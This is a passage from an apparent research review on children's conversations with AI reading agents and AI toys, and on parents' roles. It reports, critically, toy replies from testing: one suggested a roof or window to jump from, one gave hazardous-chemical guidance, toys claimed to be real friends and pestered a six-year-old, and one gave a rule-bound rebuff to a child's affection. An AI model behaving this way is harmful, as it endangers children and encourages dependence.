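| Agent, without questions | 27 | 8.7 | 3% | 1% |
| Person, with questions | 31 | 11.2 | 18% | 2% |
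| Person, without questions | 26 | 9.9 | 9% | 4% |

The questions raised comprehension by about half a standard deviation after adjustment for age, vocabulary and earlier use of voice assistants. It made no significant difference whether the agent or the person asked them. Children who heard the speaker read the story straight through did worst, so the benefits found for the speaker that asked questions shouldn't be assumed for a product that only plays stories.

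Most of these children already had strong vocabularies, with a median score at the 83rd percentile for their age in the United States. *Chatbot dialogic reading boosts comprehension for Chinese kindergarteners with higher language skills*, by Cheng, Yin and colleagues, used the same four-way design with 148 children in Beijing, who were nearly six on average and came from less well-resourced families. The chatbot again supported story comprehension and word learning about as well as a person did.

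However, the chatbot's effect on comprehension depended on how good the child's language already was. Xu and colleagues found no such pattern, but few of the children they studied had weak vocabularies. They suggested that an agent could be especially useful in families where parents lack the time or language skills for dialogic reading. If the result from Beijing holds elsewhere, some children in those families may benefit least.

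Comparing an agent with a scripted stranger also leaves out much of what a parent does. *Parent-led vs. AI-guided dialogic reading* (2025), a randomised trial, is closer to the choice families face. In it, 67 children aged five to eight learning English as a foreign language read an e-book with either a parent or an agent based on a language model. Those who read with the agent understood the story better. The two groups did about equally well at learning vocabulary and retelling the story, both immediately and in later tests.

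The trial does not show that the agent was a better conversational partner in general. Its designers built it to ask useful questions about an English text, whereas some parents may have been reading in a language they didn't speak well. A parent fluent in the book's language might do better. But for a family whose parents don't speak that language well, the comparison is fair, and the agent's advantage in comprehension could be useful.

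Age may also matter. *AI vs. Parent*, a study presented at the American Educational Research Association's 2026 meeting, followed ten children aged 3.7 to 7.7 at home for six weeks. Each child had literacy sessions with both a parent and an agent based on a language model, 150 across the study. The parents and the agent followed the lesson plan about equally well. Younger children learned more with their parents, while older ones did equally well or better with the agent.

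Unlike the single-session experiments, this design compares each child with herself, which removes differences between families. But even with 150 sessions, the study had only ten children, so two or three unusual four-year-olds could account for much of the difference between the age groups. The result is still plausible, since a younger child is harder to understand and more likely to need someone to notice that she has lost interest.

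### More talk with people

Comprehension scores were similar, but children talked more about the story with a person than with the agent. In the 2022 experiment, children who were asked questions talked about the story in 18% of the segments with a person and 13% with the agent. Without questions, the figures were 9% and 3%, a proportionally larger gap. At least half of the children who heard the agent read straight through made no comment on the story.

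Talk in the groups without questions is the best measure here of *child-led talk*, meaning conversation that the child starts or steers, because no question prompted it. The experimenter did little to encourage it, giving only a brief answer or an "okay" when a child asked something or made a remark. A parent who says "I wonder why he did that" would probably hear much more.

Xu and colleagues (2021) looked more closely at how children answered. The 90 children in their paper appear to be the same ones as in three of the four groups in the 2022 paper, since the group sizes, book and questions match, so the two papers count as one experiment. On the easier questions, the children's answers were about as long with the person (3.2 words) as with the agent (3.1). On the harder ones, their answers to the person were longer (7.8 words compared with 5.8) and used a wider range of words. Their answers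 to the person were also more relevant, but no more accurate. They spoke slightly more clearly to the agent, perhaps because they expected it to have trouble understanding them.

The person and the agent used the same script, and the agent played a recording of a real woman, so neither better replies nor a robotic voice can explain these differences. The experimenter could look at the child while the child was thinking, and may have seemed more worth impressing. In her essay, Xu suggests that children's beliefs also play a part. She says that even four-year-olds recognise that AI does not look, talk or act like a human, and sense that it doesn't have the experiences they have. A child may not bother to tell a smart speaker about her grandfather's boat if she doubts that it will understand.

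Other comparisons had mostly similar results. *Comparing Children's Verbal Engagement with an Interactive Media Character and a Human* studied 77 children aged four to seven as they watched a video and answered questions from an AI agent or a person. The children answered both equally often, accurately and relevantly, but gave the agent shorter answers. In the trial with children learning English, those who read with a parent talked more about the story and showed more emotion, while those who read with an AI agent paid more visual attention.

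Chin, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Young Children's Creative Storytelling with ChatGPT vs. Parent*, asked eight children aged five and six to make up stories with ChatGPT and with a parent. Exchanges with parents were shorter and more frequent. ChatGPT gave more positive feedback, and more of the children chose it as their favourite. Eight children are too few to say much about preferences, and ChatGPT may have appealed to them because it was new and praised their ideas. The length and frequency of exchanges could matter more over time, since a partner who talks at length gives the child fewer chances to speak.

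Xu also writes that children are more likely to steer a conversation with a person than with a machine, by adding their own thoughts or asking one question after another when something puzzles them. She regards this as the "active ingredient" of conversation for children's development. Her experiments can't confirm that, because they did not follow the children to see whether those who led more conversations developed faster. But it fits the evidence that toddlers learn words better when an adult follows their interest.

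Talk that leads away from the story is harder to judge. In the 2022 experiment, children who made more irrelevant remarks scored lower on the comprehension test, with a correlation of −0.21. Xu and colleagues suggest that the agent helped partly by keeping children's attention on the book. A remark like "I want to have a snack" distracts a child from remembering the plot. But at home, an unrelated remark might be how a parent finds out that another child pushed her daughter at nursery, even though that conversation could lower the daughter's score on a comprehension test.

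### Whether the reply has to fit

The reading agent's designers tried to make its replies fit what the child had said. Xu and colleagues (2021) credit this for much of its success, but an experiment without any AI raises doubts about that explanation.

In *Preschoolers Benefit Equally From Video Chat, Pseudo-Contingent Video, and Live Book Reading*, Gaudreau, King and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 58 four-year-olds to hear a story from an experimenter in person, on a video call, or in a recorded video. All three versions included the same ten questions. The live and video-chat readers responded to what the child said. The recorded reader paused for about six seconds after each question, then gave every child the same reply. For example, after asking for the child's favourite colour, she always said she liked that one too. She also said "That's right!" to a child who had said nothing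 when she asked what looked different in a picture.

The researchers then measured vocabulary and comprehension in six ways and found no significant difference between the three groups on any measure. The children had learned something from the story, because they did better on four of the six measures than 11 others who had not yet heard it. These results suggest that four-year-olds can follow a short story and pick up some of its words without getting fitting replies.

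The children responded to about nine of the ten questions from the live and video-chat readers but to fewer than six from the recording. Children who gave the live and video-chat readers more accurate answers also tended to retell the story better afterwards, but there was almost no such link with the recording. Gaudreau and colleagues suggest that a responsive reader could help a child build on a good answer, although the groups were too small to be confident about this.

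The experiment also had only about 19 children in each group, so it had a good chance of detecting only a very large difference, of roughly 0.9 standard deviations. It could have missed a sizable benefit from fitting replies. The recording was much plainer than most children's videos, with one woman reading in a bare room and speaking directly to the viewer.

Contingent replies seem to matter more for younger children. Gaudreau and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which two-year-olds learned new words from an adult on a video call, but not from a recording of an adult teaching another child. The recording also did not address the viewer or wait for her to answer, so the lack of contingent replies may not fully explain the difference. Still, together with the evidence that babies adjust their babbling to well-timed responses, the experiment suggests that a four-year-old can learn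 from a much less responsive partner than a baby or toddler can.

It is unclear which part of a conversation with a reading agent raises comprehension. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the agent either asked questions and judged the answers or did neither. None of the experiments included an agent that asked a question, waited six seconds and carried on whatever the child said. If such an agent worked equally well, most of the benefit would come from the questions, perhaps because they make the child stop and think. A simple story player could then help children as much, but a high comprehension score would be weak evidence that a child had a good conversation with the agent.

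### What equal test scores leave open

The 2021 analysis found no statistically significant difference between children who answered a person's questions and those who answered the agent's, but the results fit with the person being considerably better as well as with the two being equal. After adjusting for age and vocabulary, children who answered the person's questions scored 0.20 standard deviations higher (p = 0.29). Working backwards from that p-value gives a plausible range from about 0.57 in the person's favour to 0.17 in the agent's. For comparison, the whole benefit of hearing questions was 0.64 with the person and 0.44 with the agent.

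The tests were narrow. In the 2022 experiment, children answered questions about a book they had just heard. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the children remembered it a month later or used longer sentences in everyday conversation. Gaudreau and colleagues point out that children who read with an adult also learn about print, such as how written words relate to spoken ones, and that reading with a parent is a different emotional experience from using an e-book alone. Their comprehension tests could not measure either.

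Single-session experiments also leave out most of what a parent knows about the child. A father who reads to his daughter every night knows that she is afraid of storms and has just learned the word "anchor", and he can choose his questions accordingly. The experimenters had met the children only briefly or not at all, which put them in much the same position as the machine. Gaudreau and colleagues expect responsive readers to have a greater advantage across several sessions, because they can learn about the child's skills and interests.

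The agent could also have an advantage over time, because it asks questions the same way on the fortieth evening as on the first, while a tired parent might be skipping pages by then. Xu and colleagues note that programmes of dialogic reading with adults, typically lasting four to eight weeks, have improved children's general language ability, and they think an agent might achieve something similar. But children may grow bored with it, although in the ELLA trial they used the robot on an average of 5.9 of the eight days.

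Studies of newer chatbots have also been fairly short. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a systematic review, includes a two-week study of how American children aged six to ten look for information at home and how far they trust AI. Two weeks is enough time to see what children ask, but probably not whether they start asking their parents less.

Even if children did equally well on every test with a reading agent and a human partner, that would not settle whether the agent complements or replaces a parent. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their 2022 experiment considered the agent only as a replacement for a human partner. They suggest studying agents with and without parents present, and Xu has since worked on an agent that prompts parents to join in.

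A 15-minute session contains 180 five-second segments. A child talks about the story in about 32 of them (18%) when a person asks the questions, compared with about 23 when the agent does. That is a difference of about nine segments, but if the agent reads the bedtime story instead of her father, she loses all 32 segments of talk with him, however much she says to the agent.

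## When a child brings feelings to a machine

A four-year-old comes home upset because her best friend played with someone else all day. Normally she would hang around the kitchen until her mother asked what was wrong, but now she has a talking bear in her room, and she tells the bear. If it answers kindly and she feels better, she has less reason to go to the kitchen. Her mother never hears about the friend, so she can't bring it up at bedtime or mention it to the nursery teacher. If the bear answers badly and the girl is still upset, she may go to her mother after all, or conclude that being sad isn't worth mentioning.

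A toy that comforts well could therefore displace more of a parent's attention than a clumsy one. Most criticism of AI toys is about their bad replies. Better technology will probably make those less common, but the mother won't learn what happened from a better reply. The loss would also barely show in a count of conversational turns, since a talk about a lost friend might take only ten.

### The Cambridge study of Gabbo

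The University of Cambridge's study of Gabbo, a soft toy made by Curio, came out in March 2026. It was the first systematic study of how toys that use generative AI might affect children up to the age of five. According to the university's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, the researchers filmed 14 children playing with Gabbo at London children's centres. They then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the conversation along. They also surveyed early-years educators and held focus groups and workshops with practitioners and 19 leaders of children's charities. The project concentrated on areas with high levels of disadvantage.

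When one three-year-old told Gabbo "I'm sad", it replied, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot. Let's keep the fun going," and asked what they should talk about next. Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns* (2026) explains that the toy had misheard him as saying "you're sad". When a five-year-old said "I love you", the toy replied, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." Another three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, and it answered, "I can't open the present," and changed the subject. Spichak adds that when a child told the toy it was time to sleep, it said it did not sleep.

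These replies went wrong for different reasons. Better speech recognition might have prevented the first. The second sounds like a safety rule written for adults, and Jenny Gibson, who co-wrote the study, told Dezeen that it may be "overcompensation". She thinks a toy should not say that it loves the child, but could deflect the remark warmly. With the imaginary present, the toy needed to pretend. A child can play the same game with an ordinary teddy bear by supplying the bear's half.

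The children were often affectionate towards Gabbo. They hugged and kissed it and said they loved it, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. Several became visibly frustrated when it seemed not to listen. Emily Goodacre, the study's other author, says the affection may simply reflect a vivid imagination. She worries that children may share their feelings with a toy instead of an adult, and get no comfort from either if the toy misreads them.

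The filmed sessions do not show the toy keeping children's feelings from their parents. Gabbo sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's, so at least some parents were close enough to hear what their child said. To find out whether a toy keeps feelings from parents, researchers would have to know what children tell it when they are alone. The study also did not compare Gabbo with an ordinary toy or a busy adult, and many tired parents have also changed the subject when a child said "I'm sad." With 14 children and one toy, the replies are good evidence that such failures occur, but not of how often or whether they do lasting harm.

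Nearly half of the educators surveyed did not know where to find reliable information on AI safety for young children, and 69% said the sector needed more guidance. *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?*, which covers the survey, focus groups and a workshop, found that people in the sector could imagine these toys helping with language and communication but thought it inappropriate for them to act as friends, and worried that only families with money would benefit. Parents were wary about privacy and attachment but often keen on the toys, and one told the researchers, "If it's sold, I want to buy it."

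The Cambridge report recommends that regulators limit how far toys encourage children to befriend or confide in them, and that they tighten controls on other companies' access to AI models. It recommends that manufacturers write clearer privacy policies, and that they test toys with children and consult safeguarding specialists before launch. It also recommends safety labels. Goodacre told Spichak that a label should describe the training data, the guardrails and the underlying model, much as a food label gives nutritional information. A parent might learn more from a label that described what the toy does when a child is upset.

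The report suggests that families research a toy before buying it, play with it together, talk about what it says, and keep it in a shared room. The last suggestion most directly addresses the problem of the girl and her bear, because if she is in the kitchen when she tells the bear about her friend, her mother can hear.

### Toys that claim to be friends

The toys that Common Sense Media tested for its January 2026 assessment went much further than Gabbo in returning affection. A tester told Miko 3, a small robot, that they loved it and asked whether it liked talking to them as much as they liked talking to it. "Not as much as I like you," it answered. When a tester raised concerns to Bondu, a stuffed toy, about overuse, it replied, "I'm real as your friend." Bondu also sent several follow-up messages when a tester who had given their age as six stopped replying.

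Common Sense Media rated 27% of the toys' outputs inappropriate for children, but it does not say how many outputs it rated. Its testers deliberately raised difficult subjects, so a child chatting about dinosaurs would probably get fewer inappropriate replies.

The assessment compares that figure with its survey of parents, in which only 4% of those whose children used AI toys reported that the toy had said something inappropriate, and concludes that the real rate is much higher. But the two figures measure different things, since the first comes from testing the limits and the second from ordinary use. The survey's more telling result is that 33% of these parents were unsure whether the toy had ever said anything inappropriate. Those parents have probably also missed much of what their children said to the toy.

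Some toys send parents alerts and transcripts. When a tester whose account listed an age of eight made several statements about self-harm, one toy, Bondu, responded appropriately and flagged the exchange for a parent to review. In the next exchange, it gave guidance about hazardous household chemicals and flagged nothing. The testers also found that alerts described as "real-time" arrived late and that some transcripts were missing words. None of the toys had safeguards against a child becoming too attached.

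Referral to an adult sometimes came at the wrong moment. When a tester pressed the button to stop a song, Miko 3 told the tester to check with a grown-up and kept playing it. But when a tester with a stated age of eight asked for more places to jump from, it suggested a tree, a bench, "your roof, or a window", an exchange a parent would want to know about.

Common Sense Media advises against AI toys for children aged five and under, and recommends caution up to age 12. Its testers observed the toys saying unsuitable things. No children took part in the tests, so its claim that the toys create dependency in children is a prediction based on how the toys behave.

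For *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Aayushi Dangol and colleagues studied eight children aged 6 to 11, who spent two sessions with three Curio toys, including Gabbo and Grem, in October 2025. The children belonged to a university design group and were used to working with researchers. They played freely, then completed comic strips in which something had gone wrong with a toy.

At first the children treated the toys like a new classmate, asking about birthdays and favourite colours. When Grem said its favourite number was seven, a girl called Ivy (the names are pseudonyms) hugged it. She was disappointed that Gabbo had no phone number, because she wanted it to be able to talk to them at any time. But the children also teased the toys, called them "dumb" and "ugly", and talked about throwing them in the ocean. The toys responded cheerfully and often apologised. When asked whether it had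 chocolate on its face, one replied, "my favorite candy is you."

Dangol and colleagues worry that a child who insults a toy and gets only warmth in return doesn't learn where the limits are, whereas she would if a friend walked off. They also saw the teasing escalate when nothing happened in response. But the children wouldn't necessarily treat a friend the same way. Children have always been rough with toys, and several of these children were clearly testing whether the toy understood them.

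One comic showed a toy calling an upset child a "cry baby". A girl named Sofia drew the child arguing with the toy and, when that failed, asking her sister for help. In another, a toy repeated a child's secret in front of the family. Elias drew himself throwing the toy in the bin, while Ivy thought it should apologise and decided not to tell it secrets again. The children were imagining these reactions with adults in the room, and most were older than the Cambridge group. Still, their responses suggest a problem for toys that alert parents, because a child may see the alert as a betrayal and stop confiding in the toy. It is unclear whether she would then confide in a parent.

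### Using a device to calm a child

Parents have been handing upset children phones and tablets for years, so there is longer-term evidence on what happens when a device helps calm a tantrum. *Frequently using digital devices to soothe young children may backfire* (Mostafavi) describes a study of 422 children aged three to five, led by University of Michigan paediatrician Jenny Radesky between 2018 and 2020. Parents reported how often they used devices to calm their child, and the researchers tracked the children's emotional reactivity for six months. More frequent use was associated with more sudden mood changes and greater impulsivity, particularly among boys and children who were already impulsive or intense.

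According to Radesky, using a device to calm a child deprives both parent and child of practice in handling difficult feelings. A father who says "You're angry because we had to leave the park" gives his son a word for the feeling and shows that he understands it. If he hands over a phone, the crying may stop sooner, but neither of them gets that practice. The quick relief also rewards them both, which makes them more likely to use the phone next time.

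Konok, Binet and colleagues (2024), in *Cure for tantrums?*, followed 265 Canadian families for a year, starting when the children were about three and a half. Parents rated how often they let the child use media "to calm them down when they are upset". A year later, the researchers compared the temperament of children whose parents did this regularly (38%) with that of children whose parents did it never or rarely (62%), adjusting for temperament at the start, screen time, parenting stress, income and other factors.

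On a seven-point scale, children in the second group scored 0.30 points higher for anger (about a quarter of a standard deviation). They scored 0.18 points lower (a little over a fifth of a standard deviation) for *effortful control*, the ability to concentrate and hold back an impulse. Impulsivity did not differ between the groups. Angrier children also seemed more likely to get a device later, but this result was not statistically significant.

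Konok and colleagues write that calming a child with a device "hinders" self-regulation, which is a stronger claim than their evidence allows. The same parent answered the question about devices and the questions about temperament, so a parent having a hard year may have reported both more device use and a more difficult temperament. With only two rounds of data, the researchers also could not fully separate change within a family from lasting differences between families. The first round fell during a Covid lockdown, when many parents had few alternatives.

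Other results are less consistent. *Problematic Digital Technology Use Measures in Children Aged 0 to 6 Years*, a review, describes a study that found no link between using devices to regulate children's emotions during lockdown and their behavioural problems afterwards. Konok and colleagues cite another study that found the link only among children who had initially shown little negative emotion. This is nearly the opposite of Radesky's finding that reactive children were most at risk. Frequently using devices to calm children may well do some harm, but the effect is probably small, and it is unclear which children are most vulnerable.

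It might also depend on whether an adult is involved. *Does Parental Media Soothing Lead to the Risk of Callous–Unemotional Behaviors* mentions a study of Chinese preschoolers in which active media use was associated with better emotion regulation, but only when a caregiver kept the children good company.

Unlike a cartoon, a talking toy could respond to the child's particular feeling. It might say "That sounds disappointing," which is close to what Radesky recommends that parents do. A child could conceivably learn something from this, just as preschoolers learn from a reading agent's questions. But the toy was not at the park, and it can't pick her up. Her father would also still lose practice at calming her, which he will need when the toy isn't working.

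### Parental sensitivity and hours apart

The charge that AI toys damage the bond between parent and child is separate from, and more serious than, the concern that children lose some practice with feelings. Researchers usually assess that bond in babies with the Strange Situation, a procedure devised by the psychologist Mary Ainsworth. A parent twice leaves the baby in an unfamiliar playroom for a few minutes, then returns. A securely attached baby may cry when her father leaves, but when he returns she seeks him out, settles and starts playing again.

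Ainsworth attributed much of this security to *sensitivity*, which means noticing a baby's signals, reading them correctly and responding accordingly. In *Sensitivity and Attachment* (1997), Marianne De Wolff and Marinus van IJzendoorn combined 21 studies of 1,099 babies and found a correlation of 0.24 between a mother's sensitivity and her baby's security. Sensitivity therefore accounts for about 6% of the variation in security, so it matters, but it is far from the only influence.

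Experiments suggest that parents' sensitivity affects children's security. *Less Is More* (2003), by Marian Bakermans-Kranenburg and colleagues, combined trials of programmes meant to improve early parenting. In the randomised trials, the programmes raised parents' sensitivity by 0.33 standard deviations and children's security by 0.20. A toy that made a parent much less responsive could presumably make a child less secure. But to have an effect of similar size, it would have to change the parent's behaviour about as much as a programme designed to change it, and nobody has shown that a toy does so.

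Time apart seems to matter less to a baby's attachment than her mother's sensitivity. In 1997, a childcare study by the American National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD) reported on the attachment of 1,153 babies at 15 months. The mother's sensitivity predicted whether a baby was securely attached to her. Neither the hours the baby spent in other people's care nor the quality of that care did so on its own. But babies whose mothers were among the least sensitive were less likely to be secure if their childcare was also poor, took up more than minimal hours, or changed several times.

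This finding makes it hard to argue that an hour with a talking bear will weaken attachment simply because it is time away from a parent. But the study compared different amounts of human care, so it doesn't show that the bear is harmless. A baby who bumps her head at nursery gets comfort from a person who can see the bump and hold her. The babies were also younger than most children who use AI toys. A four-year-old has usually formed her main attachments already, so a toy would have to alter an existing bond rather than stop one from forming.

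The exception in the NICHD findings may be more relevant to AI toys than the average result. If the same pattern held for toys, one would pose little risk to a child whose parents usually respond when she is upset, and more to a child whose parents seldom do. The second child also has more reason to confide in the toy. She might gain something from it if she would otherwise get no reply, so it is hard to predict whether the toy would help or harm her.

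### The robot nanny debate

Researchers were debating machines and attachment before toys could hold a conversation. In *The Crying Shame of Robot Nannies* (2010), the robotics and AI researchers Noel Sharkey and Amanda Sharkey considered what would happen if robots replaced a child's main carers for part or all of the time. They raised concerns about privacy, deception and robots physically restraining children, but their main worry, based on research into attachment disorders, was that a child left largely to a robot could suffer serious emotional harm. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson replied the same year with *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*.

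For a child looked after by a robot nearly all day, the evidence favours the Sharkeys. In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, researchers randomly assigned young children living in Romanian institutions to foster families or to continued institutional care. Those who went to foster families were later more likely to be securely attached. The institutions fed and sheltered the children, but each adult looked after many of them and staff changed often, so few children had anyone who reliably responded to them. A robot that kept a child safe and fed would not obviously be better in this respect.

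Bryson's position fits the evidence better for a device that fills a small part of the day. Some of the toys that Common Sense Media tested came with 30 free hours a month, or about one hour a day. Even a child who used all of it would have about 11 waking hours left. If she spent those with her parents or other responsive adults, nothing in the NICHD results suggests that the hour would make her insecure.

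Much of the disagreement is about how many hours a machine takes over, and whether it also handles the moments when the child is most upset. Sixty minutes of jokes and songs in the afternoon would leave a child's attachment to her parents much as it was. Ten minutes at two in the morning, when she wakes from a nightmare and tells her talking bear instead of calling for her father, could matter more. The NICHD study counted hours, so it can't resolve this disagreement.

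### Warnings about today's toys, and the case of the teddy bear

The paediatric surgeon Dana Suskind, in *Are AI Toys Safe for Children?*, advises parents to avoid AI toys for play. She fears that such toys will lead children "away from healthy attachment", and that some children will bond more easily with machines than with people. Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back* calls a similar risk "emotional substitution". The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, a critic of smartphones in childhood, has also warned against AI toys.

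Part of Suskind's case rests on the "social gate", the psychologist Patricia Kuhl's proposal that young children's brains are primed to learn through social interaction. This would explain why babies learn language much better from a live person than from a screen. In an interview for NPR's *The Trojan Teddy Bear* (2026), Suskind argues that AI, unlike television, can open this gate because it responds to the child. She also cites research in which the brain regions involved in social skills in babies as young as six months responded to robots as they did to people.

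The first half of this argument is plausible. Two-year-olds can learn words from a responsive adult on a video call, so a device that responds well might teach them too. But Kuhl's hypothesis is about learning, and a child can learn from someone without being attached to them. Similar brain activity also doesn't show that a frightened baby would crawl to a robot. Showing attachment would require testing whether an upset child goes to the toy or to a parent when both are available, and none of the studies of AI toys described here did that.

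Suskind's other main argument is that children learn from friction, such as when parents get distracted or siblings grab toys, and from making up afterwards. She worries that a toy that is always patient and agreeable might leave a child less willing to put up with people. Today's toys are agreeable, as their replies to insults show, but they still frustrate children. Elias complained that a toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times" after his attempts to switch it off failed. Making up afterwards seems to be missing, however. A mother who has misunderstood her son can notice his expression, apologise and try again, whereas Gabbo went straight on to the next topic. No one has yet tested whether children who use these toys become less patient with other people.

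People who are less worried point out that children have always loved things that could not love them back. Suskind herself grants that children have bonded and talked with toys "since the beginning of time". The evidence on comfort objects is reassuring. In a 1975 experiment, Richard Passman and Paul Weisberg put young children in an unfamiliar room. Children attached to a blanket played and explored about as much when they had it with them as other children did when their mother was present. Needing a blanket at bedtime is an ordinary part of growing up, and parents don't usually see the blanket as a rival.

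But a blanket can't answer, so a child who wants to know whether her friend will play with her tomorrow still has to ask a person. She also decides everything her doll says. Suskind suspects that inventing both sides of a conversation exercises the imagination more than answering a machine does, which is reasonable but untested. The Cambridge children's experience slightly supports this, because their toy refused a present and a bedtime, and they could have pretended that a doll accepted both.

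Television characters are a closer comparison because they speak to children and sometimes express affection. For decades Fred Rogers told American preschoolers that he liked them just the way they were, and few people think he damaged their attachment to their parents. But he said the same thing to every child, and the programme ended after half an hour. He couldn't ask a crying child what was wrong or send another message when a child wandered off. An AI toy can do both, so we can learn little from the history of television about the features that worry Suskind most.

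NPR notes that many earlier technologies for occupying children also raised fears that they would rot children's brains, and that history should make people cautious about confident predictions of harm. Suskind thinks AI tools can help some children practise reading or social skills if a caregiver is closely involved, and she doesn't claim that ten minutes with an AI toy will ruin a child's future. Her advice is a precaution, and following it deprives a child of little, because an ordinary toy bear can take the place of a talking one.

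As of late 2026, there appears to be no long-term study of children who use AI toys. *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* covered seven studies, which dealt with AI literacy, toy design and the experience of using the toys. It found little or no evidence about effects on development or mental health. In October 2026, *If My Toy Could Talk* still described research on children's actual interactions with these toys as limited. Toys built on large language models have been on sale for only a few years, so even the first children to own one as toddlers are still in primary school.

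## Assistants that bring the parent into the conversation

Most of the devices described so far talk to the child and leave the parent to decide whether to join in. A few research groups have instead built reading agents meant to get parent and child talking to each other. These agents rely mainly on the *parent prompt*, a question or suggestion intended to start that conversation, and on staying quiet afterwards so that they don't answer in the parent's place.

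### How Rosita hands over to the parent

*Rosita Reads With My Family* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2023) describes an e-book for Latino families in the United States. Its agent is Rosita, a Sesame Street character from Mexico, who understands English, Spanish and a mixture of the two. In the story, her grandmother visits and shows her and Elmo how to make guacamole and salsa.

After each page, Rosita asks the child a question about the story, such as where she and her grandmother can get the ingredients. As in Xu's earlier reading agent, software compares the child's answer with the answers the designers expected. If none match, or the child is silent, Rosita asks an easier version of the question, often as a choice: "Should Abuela go to the market or go to the farm?" If that fails too, she gives the answer and explains it without saying the child was wrong.

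She then asks what the designers call a family question on the same topic. For example, she mentions that she loves making guacamole with her grandmother and asks, "What food do you like to make in your family?" This time she stays silent instead of judging the answer or replying to it, and reads the next page once the parent or child touches the screen.

The software can check the answer to the child's question because that answer is in the story, but only the family knows the answer to the second question. A chatbot could still respond to that answer ("Pizza? Yum!"), but then the child would have less reason to turn to his mother, who remembers the evening they burnt one. Because the silence has no time limit, she can also think of something else to ask, and a slow talker can finish his sentence.

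The researchers tried the script on 20 bilingual children and dropped questions that confused them or got little response. An experimenter read the story in those trials, so the results showed whether children could answer the family questions but not whether the questions would get a family talking.

### Who led the conversation

To find that out, Xu and colleagues invited 18 parents, each with a child aged three to six, to read with Rosita at a community centre. They analysed 17 of the pairs, leaving out one because the child wouldn't sit at the table. They counted everything a parent and child said between one of Rosita's questions and the next as a single exchange. Parents spoke in 91% of exchanges and children in 80%.

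The researchers also classified each exchange by who led it. Rosita led 35.8%, with the child simply answering her. Rosita and the parent led 32.0% together, usually because the parent repeated Rosita's question or gave a hint. Parents led 29.8% by raising a new topic or asking their own question, and children led 2.5%.

These figures don't fit together. By the researchers' definition, parents did not speak at all in the 35.8% of exchanges that Rosita led, so they can have spoken in no more than 64.2%. The coders may have ignored brief remarks such as "good" when deciding who led, in which case the 91% includes a lot of talk that added little to the conversation.

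The clearest result is that the type of question affected who led the exchange. Rosita led most exchanges that followed a child question, and parents led most that followed a family question, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). Xu and colleagues write "vast majority" in both cases, which overstates how often parents led. Since Rosita asks one question of each type per page, about half the exchanges followed a family question, and parents can have led at most 60% of those.

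Rosita's question about the family's favourite food started one of the few exchanges that a child led. The child chose spaghetti and then asked the parent, "Yeah, but what do you like?" The parent liked rice and beans. "Rice and beans? I thought you like Mexican food," said the child. "Yeah, that's Mexican food," the parent replied, and asked whether the child liked tacos. None of this was in the story, and Rosita did not join in.

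Children led only 2.5% of exchanges, which is a little disappointing given Xu's view that a child's own questions and ideas are what make conversation valuable. The counting method partly explains the low figure, because every exchange began with a question from Rosita. If a child pointed at Elmo's shopping list while Rosita was reading and asked what it said, the researchers had no separate category for a conversation started by the child. Rosita also asked two questions after every page, which may have given children fewer chances to start a conversation.

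### Rosita at home

Parents who come to a community centre to read with their child will probably do so, but at home a parent might start the e-book and go to make dinner. In *A Home Study of Parent-Child Co-Reading with a Bilingual Conversational Agent*, He, Levine and colleagues (2024) lent five families a tablet with two Rosita books for a week and suggested reading the books at least once in each language. The families averaged 7.8 reading sessions of about 15 minutes each.

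Family questions led to an average of 4.85 conversational turns between child and parent, compared with 1.51 between child and Rosita. The number of turns with parents varied widely (standard deviation 4.92), so some questions or families must have produced long conversations and others almost none. Parents also took part at home, mostly when Rosita invited them. They contributed 52% of what people said after a family question and 23% after a child question.

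The five families had 1,243 turns over the week, or about 36 per family per day, while the median four-year-old in the Australian recordings had 704 a day. The two studies may have counted turns differently, but by these figures Rosita would have added only about 5% to a typical day's total, even if she displaced no other conversation. Any benefit would have to come largely from what families talked about. One parent liked a question about what to grow in a garden, because her child spends a lot of time in one with his grandparents.

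In a larger 2025 study, *Promoting parent-child shared reading with a bilingual conversational agent*, 15 families used Rosita at home for a week. Children talked a good deal in both languages and learned new words, and the books led to "meaningful conversations" between parents and children. As with the ELLA trial, a week is too short to tell whether parents would keep joining in.

One parent in the five-family pilot told He and colleagues, "I think we'll do more family discussion now about books." If that happened, Rosita would have increased conversation even on evenings when the family didn't use the tablet, but the researchers would have had to return months later to find out.

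### Choosing how much to take part

Rosita asks every family the same questions. Another approach is to show the parent suggestions and let her choose which to use. For *StoryBuddy*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022) first interviewed ten families and held design sessions with four more parents. The parents wanted to be part of story time, but they also wanted something to occupy a child while they were in a meeting. One mother knew she should ask questions as she read but said that sometimes "I can't even think of anything off the top of my head".

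StoryBuddy has two modes. When the parent is there, she reads from a screen that shows the story alongside questions that a language model wrote about it. She can ask one, ignore them or make up her own. If she marks the child's answer as right or wrong, the software suggests a follow-up. She can also let the software read, ask the questions or judge the answers. When she is away, the software does all three, although she can choose the questions beforehand and check the child's answers afterwards.

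Twelve parents and their children tried both modes over a video call. Seven parents picked from the suggested questions, while two asked all of them in order. Five never used the follow-ups, and another four skipped some, for instance when the child was getting impatient. A parent can judge that from the child's face, which Rosita can't do.

Five parents let the software read the whole story. They may not have talked less as a result, since a parent who isn't reading can give the child more attention, but Zhang and colleagues recorded only which features the families used and did not count conversational turns. All the parents had at least a bachelor's degree, and most already read to their children several times a week, so they may have needed the suggestions less than other families would.

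Children put less effort into answering the software's questions when it ran the session by itself. One child ignored every question, and six moved on after a single attempt whether or not the software had accepted their answer. Only two kept trying until they got it right. The children's parents sat beside them throughout but had been told not to help, so the test does not show what children would do alone.

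Ten of the 12 parents said StoryBuddy could reduce the burden of storytelling, and one described it as useful "when the parents feel tired or lazy". On such an evening, the second mode displaces conversation between parent and child only if the parent would otherwise have read to the child. Letting the parent leave makes the product more useful to a busy family, but also makes it easier to use as a substitute for the parent.

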